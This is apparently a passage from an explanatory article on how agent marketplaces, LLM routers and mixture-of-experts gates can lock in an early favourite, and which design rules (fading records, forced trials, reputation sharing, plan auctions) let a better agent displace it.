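There is no rerun of any of these systems either. The closest case is a network in *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026), where agents worked on a shared canvas and started every session identical. The paper reports that some agents were imitated more than others because they happened to predict the canvas better at the time. They led only while one motif was developing, and different agents took over when something unexpected appeared elsewhere on the canvas. Luck may have decided who led, but no agent kept the lead permanently, and no better agent was available because all of them were the same.

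Logs from an agent marketplace, a tool registry or a model gateway (a service that routes requests to different models) would be more informative, because their customers choose suppliers for real work. None of the studies of these three systems uses such logs to track early leaders.

In *Measuring social mobility in temporal networks*, Barnes, Nicosia and Clegg (2025) calculate how well the number of links a member gains in one period predicts the number it gains in the next, using data from 26 real networks. In a marketplace, the same calculation would show whether early leaders keep attracting new customers. It would not show whether quality or luck was the reason, since a good supplier and a lucky one could both grow steadily.

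Independent tests of quality would help separate the effects of early luck and quality, even without rerunning the marketplace. Suppose such tests showed that 1,000 suppliers all do 60 per cent of jobs correctly. By chance, about 216 of them would succeed at their first three jobs and about 64 would fail at all three. If the lucky group still received much more work after thousands of jobs, the difference would be due to early luck. If some of the lucky suppliers had also become brokers, even though better suppliers were available throughout, the log would be direct evidence of the kind of lock-in the models predict.

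## Designs that let a better agent displace an early favourite

Developers and marketplace operators can choose rules that make an early lead easier to undo. Some rules limit how long a result counts or how much work a busy agent receives. Others determine whose reports to believe, who tries newcomers and whether past records matter at all. None of these rules works against every cause of lock-in, and some can preserve a lead gained by luck.

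### Letting old results fade

In the five-agent example, agent C tries A, which handles 60 per cent of tasks correctly, and B, which handles 90 per cent. If A succeeds and B fails, a greedy C keeps using A forever. If C instead counts only its last 20 tasks, B's failure drops out of the count after 20 more tasks. C then has no record of B, so it tries B again, and B has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding and taking over the work.

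But C also forgets A's failures. After 20 tasks with B, it tries A again. If A succeeds, its record of one out of one looks better than B's typical 18 out of 20, and C stays with A until it fails. C therefore gives A about 2.5 tasks for every 20 it gives B. A longer window reduces this waste but delays B's second chance.

| Length of window | Wait for B's second chance | Share of later tasks that go to A | Typical error in a 60 per cent agent's measured success rate |
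|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks | 20 tasks | 11% | 11 points |
| 100 tasks | 100 tasks | 2% | 5 points |
| 500 tasks | 500 tasks | 0.5% | 2 points |

Many systems let old results fade instead of dropping them all at once. Fading alone would not help B, because its only result is a failure, so its estimated success rate stays at zero however little weight that result has. The agent rating B must also become less sure of its old estimate and more willing to check it.

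*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) presents a router that chooses a language model for each request by expected quality and price. Each result loses 0.3 per cent of its remaining weight with every later request, so it keeps 37 per cent of its original weight after 333 requests and 5 per cent after 1,000. While a model is idle, its estimated quality stays the same but its exploration bonus grows, up to 14 times its normal size.

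In a simulation with stored scores, Taberner-Miller lowered the quality of one model, Mistral-Large, by about 18 per cent for 608 requests. With a moderate budget, the model's share of requests fell from 71 to 50 per cent. After Taberner-Miller restored the model's quality, its share recovered only to 54 per cent over the next 608 requests.

### Sending work away from busy agents

When a popular agent is overloaded, its rivals get some of the work and a chance to improve their records. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DEALS*, designed a system in which each agent can do a task itself or forward it to a neighbour. Agent i gives neighbour j the score

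(Bᵢ − Bⱼ) + V(qⱼ − qᵢ).

B is the number of tasks of that type an agent has waiting or in progress, and q is its success rate on that type. The agent forwards the task to its highest-scoring neighbour if that score is above 1. The constant V sets how much success counts relative to workload. At V = 80, a success rate 10 percentage points higher offsets a queue eight tasks longer.

However, DEALS updates the success rates only during a warm-up phase. After that, only the queues change, so an agent that was unlucky in the warm-up may receive overflow work but cannot use it to improve its score. DEALS starts every agent with the equivalent of one success and one failure, so after a single task a lucky agent has a rate of two thirds and an unlucky one has a rate of one third. At V = 80, that difference is equivalent to 27 queued tasks.

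The warm-up in the mathematics test had 700 problems, so most records were probably long enough to limit the effect of luck. A market that newcomers keep joining has no single warm-up phase. Overflow work would help a good agent catch up in such a market only if the success rates kept changing.

### Routers that collapse onto a favourite

Routers that learn from training data often send nearly everything to one model. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026) tested several of these routers on a benchmark with eleven models. As the budget grew, some sent almost every request to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive model. A perfect router that chose the cheapest of the equally good models would have used GPT-4 for less than 20 per cent of requests.

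To find out why routers preferred expensive models, Lai and colleagues split each model's score into its average over all requests and a part that varied with the request. When two models were equally good, one type of router preferred the more expensive one 97.6 per cent of the time with the full scores and 98.6 per cent with the averages alone. The varying part alone produced no such preference in any of the three types of router that strongly favoured expensive models, and adding random noise to the scores did not produce one either. The bias is systematic, so giving the cheaper models more trials would not necessarily remove it.

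EquiRouter ranks models by quality and learns to prefer the cheaper one when quality is about equal. On one benchmark, it matched GPT-4's performance at 89 per cent of the cost.

A router can also rely too heavily on a weak model. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) describes one that almost always chose the smallest model, which was the correct choice for 79 per cent of requests in one test. Its accuracy was lower than the best possible choices would have achieved, by 8 percentage points on general instructions, 28 on academic questions and 44 on medical ones.

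Luck may matter more when a router learns from a single result per question. *Breaking the Tie* (2026) attributes collapse to noise in such results and reduces that noise by pooling results from similar questions. But each new model requires another round of evaluation before the router can use it.

Early luck can even create real differences in quality. A mixture-of-experts model contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a gate that selects which of them process each input. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (2019) explains that the gate and the experts all behave randomly at first, so the gate can't determine which expert to credit for a good result. An expert that happens to be chosen gets more training, improves and is then more likely to be chosen again.

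Developers commonly train with a penalty that applies when a few experts receive most of the inputs. *All Routes Lead to Collapse* (2026) describes this penalty as a way to limit concentration. It also sends some inputs to less suitable experts.

*Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters* (2026) instead weakens the feedback between the gate and the experts. Its gate receives the raw input rather than a version that training has reshaped to suit the favourite. This kept several experts in use, while a comparable design ended up using only one. The method works only if different experts are better at different inputs.

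Agents that learn on the job could have the same problem. If an early favourite has improved through practice, replacing it may bring no immediate gain, even if a rival would have done just as well with the same practice.

### Combining an agent's own evidence with others' reports

An agent whose own dealings have misled it may learn the truth from others. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), agents pass messages to peers whose declared interests match the content, and each agent keeps its own ratings of its peers. A rating consists of a count x of bad results and a count y of good ones, both starting at 1. After each result, the agent updates them:

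x ← 0.9x + s and y ← 0.9y + (1 − s),

where s is 1 for a bad result and 0 for a good one. The estimated chance of a bad result is x/(x + y). The agent stops sending messages to a peer once this estimate reaches 0.7.

These settings favour established peers. If an agent relies only on its own evidence, two bad results in a row exclude a newcomer, since the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.68 and then to 0.77. It would take twelve in a row to exclude a peer with a long perfect record. Two initial failures would exclude 1 per cent of newcomers that succeed 90 per cent of the time, and 16 per cent of those that succeed 60 per cent of the time.

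The old counts shrink only when a new result arrives. An excluded peer gets no more work, so its bad record doesn't fade.

Reports from other agents can help before it comes to that. When an agent receives a message from a peer, it can ask witnesses for their own counts and add a fraction of these to its rating. It accepts a report if it already trusts the witness or if the report is close enough to its current estimate. It measures the distance as

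|difference between the two estimates| / √(sum of their variances).

This test makes it harder for liars to distort ratings, but it can also keep an honest report from correcting a mistake. Suppose a witness has seen about ten results from a peer, 10 per cent of them bad. An agent with a single bad experience of that peer has a rating 2.3 standard deviations from the witness's report. For an agent that has seen about ten results, 80 per cent of them bad, the distance is 4.6. A cut-off between these values would let the report correct the first agent but not the second, so honest reports help most before an agent has formed a firm opinion.

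Li and colleagues tested the design on groups of five agents answering multiple-choice questions. When three agents were instructed to mislead the others, accuracy was 83.0 per cent with the reputation system and 33.3 per cent without it. With no such agents, the difference was only 1.3 points. The experiment did not include a mediocre agent with a lucky start, which is harder to detect than a consistent liar. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the system is vulnerable until agents have gathered enough evidence about one another.

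### Who pays for trying a newcomer

An agent that tries a newcomer bears the risk of a bad result, while everyone who can read the result benefits, so each agent would prefer that someone else go first. *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) studies how a planner can overcome this reluctance by controlling what people learn about earlier results.

Suppose one trial reveals what a partner is worth. Clients know that A is worth 40, 60 or 80 and B is worth 20 or 90, with each partner's possible values equally likely. A is worth 60 on average and B 55, so the first client chooses A. If the result is public and A turns out to be worth 60 or 80, nobody will ever try B, even though there is a 50% chance that B is better.

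A platform can do better by giving clients only a recommendation. It recommends B to the second client if A turned out to be worth 40 or 60. This client doesn't know which, so they expect A to be worth 50 on average and accept B.

If A is worth 80, the platform leaves the test of B to the third client. A third client who is told to use B knows it is equally likely that B has already proved to be worth 90 or that A is worth 80 and the platform is testing B. B is therefore worth 72.5 on average and A 65, so this client accepts too. By then B has always had a trial, at the clients' risk, and they don't know which of them tested it.

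This design works only if clients trust the platform and can't see the results themselves. It can't work with public registries such as ERC-8004, because anyone can read the feedback. *A Robust Wisdom of the Crowd* (Fershtman, 2024) identifies the conditions under which people who see past choices and results will all make the best choice for the group without any intervention.

Someone can also pay for the trials openly. In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014), Amanda Pallais reported hiring 952 randomly selected workers in an online marketplace and publishing evaluations of them. Those workers then found considerably more work than similar applicants she had not hired. The experiment suggests that some capable workers had been short of work simply because no employer wanted to pay for the first trial.

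A router can spread the burden of testing new models over all its users. ParetoBandit sends 20 requests to each new model regardless of its score. In Taberner-Miller's simulations, a good, cheap newcomer won a lasting share of requests within about 142 requests in all 80 runs, while the router rejected a bad one every time. Exploration used about 1 per cent of requests. Twenty trials may still be too few to tell apart two models of similar quality.

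Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdaptRouter* that a router exploring according to its current preferences keeps paying for its favourite and learns little about the alternatives. When models charged for every call, the team therefore asked each model every training question once and reused the results. In another test, exploring on 5 per cent of the questions gave accuracy within 1.9 points of that reached with much larger exploration budgets.

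### Judging the plan or testing everyone first

A marketplace can reduce the effect of an early failure by judging agents on their current plans instead of their past results. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026) had four agents of different sizes submit a short plan for each task. A plan's cost depended on its length and the agent's price. Its value depended on how much information the wording seemed to carry and on scores from all four agents. The plan with the lowest cost minus value became the provisional winner. Agents cheaper than the provisional winner could then revise their plans after seeing past winning and losing plans, before the final winner was chosen by the same rule.

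With the auction, the agents solved 67.3 per cent of search tasks, compared with 63.8 per cent for the largest agent alone, and cost 42 per cent less. On coding tasks, they solved 61.1 per cent, compared with 58.4 per cent for the largest agent, and cost 25 per cent less. The auctions themselves accounted for less than 1 per cent of the running cost. As examples accumulated, the smallest agent's cumulative share of search tasks rose from 3.7 to 11.1 per cent.

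Alazraki and colleagues ran the tasks in five random orders, and the group's overall accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point. The order of early events therefore made little difference to accuracy, although different agents may have done the work in different runs.

An agent that writes good plans but carries them out badly could keep winning, because its failures don't count against it. The auction's memory records which plans won but not whether they solved the task, so a style that happened to win early could spread whether or not it worked. If competing owners ran the agents, the agents would also have a reason to give low scores to their rivals' plans.

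Another option is to test all candidates on the same tasks before any of them has a record. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning Agent Routing from Early Experience* to choose between a language model answering directly and a slower agent with tools. They gave both the same 87 questions and stored their answers and response times, but no answer key. For each new question, the router looked up similar stored questions and compared how the two had behaved on them.

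Routing between the two took 60.6 per cent less time than always using the agent and performed 28.6 per cent better than always using the language model. Because every candidate answers every test question, neither can get an easier start or miss its trial because of the other's early success. But this much testing would be expensive in a market with thousands of agents. Without correct answers to check against, the router may also select a convincing but wrong answer.

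### Which remedy fits which cause

| Why a weak agent stays central | What can displace it | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| An agent stopped trying others after a bad result | Forced trials, or a bonus for neglected partners | Letting old results fade without new trials |
| Everyone reads the same misleading ratings | Paid trials, or recommendations that include some exploration | More customers who follow the ratings |
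| Customers follow popularity | Judging plans, or sending work away from busy agents | Showing how many jobs each agent has had |
| Customers prefer a certain name, type or price | Hiding labels, or choosing the cheaper of two equal agents | Longer records |
| Partners need the hub's connections | Cheaper direct links, or a coordinated move | Better information about the hub |

Exploration cannot remove a hub that everyone already knows to be weak, but lowering the cost of direct links can let agents bypass it. When L passed on a fifth of each benefit in the star around it, two spokes would each gain 4.8 from a direct link that cost 5, so reducing the cost by just over 4 per cent would make the link worthwhile. If L relayed as well as everyone else, the gain would be 2.4, and the cost would have to fall by more than half. Common standards such as A2A may help by lowering the cost of direct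 links.

The spokes could also move together. Suppose L passes on a fifth and four spokes leave to form a new star around H1. Each would earn

6 + 3 × 3.6 − 5 = 11.8,

compared with 8.6 in the old star. H1 would earn only 4, down from 8.6, so each of the four would have to pay it at least 1.15. They could easily afford this, since each gains 3.2. With only three spokes, each would earn 8.2 and nobody would want to move. A platform could organise the switch by collecting promises that take effect only when all five agents have agreed.

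### When to leave a hub alone

The drawbacks of replacing a hub can outweigh the benefits. Agents may have to negotiate new contracts, rebuild software connections and give up a partner that remembers their earlier work.

If L relays as well as everyone else, a spoke earns 27.8 per period and would earn 28.6 in a star around H1 with L at its edge. If switching left the spoke without links for one period, it would need about 35 periods to make up the loss. If L passes on only a fifth, the spoke earns 8.6 and could earn 26.2 in a star around H1 without L. It would then make up for a period without links in about half a period.

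A hub may also be central because it is the best agent available. In one test of DEALS, Huang and colleagues used three agents running on Qwen, Llama and Mistral, which had solved 66, 53 and 6 per cent of the mathematics problems on their own. When DEALS assigned problems by workload alone, it divided them almost evenly and the group solved 44 per cent. At V = 80, the Qwen agent completed 138 of the 140 problems and accuracy rose to 74 per cent. Dividing the work evenly to prevent a hub would therefore have made this group less accurate.
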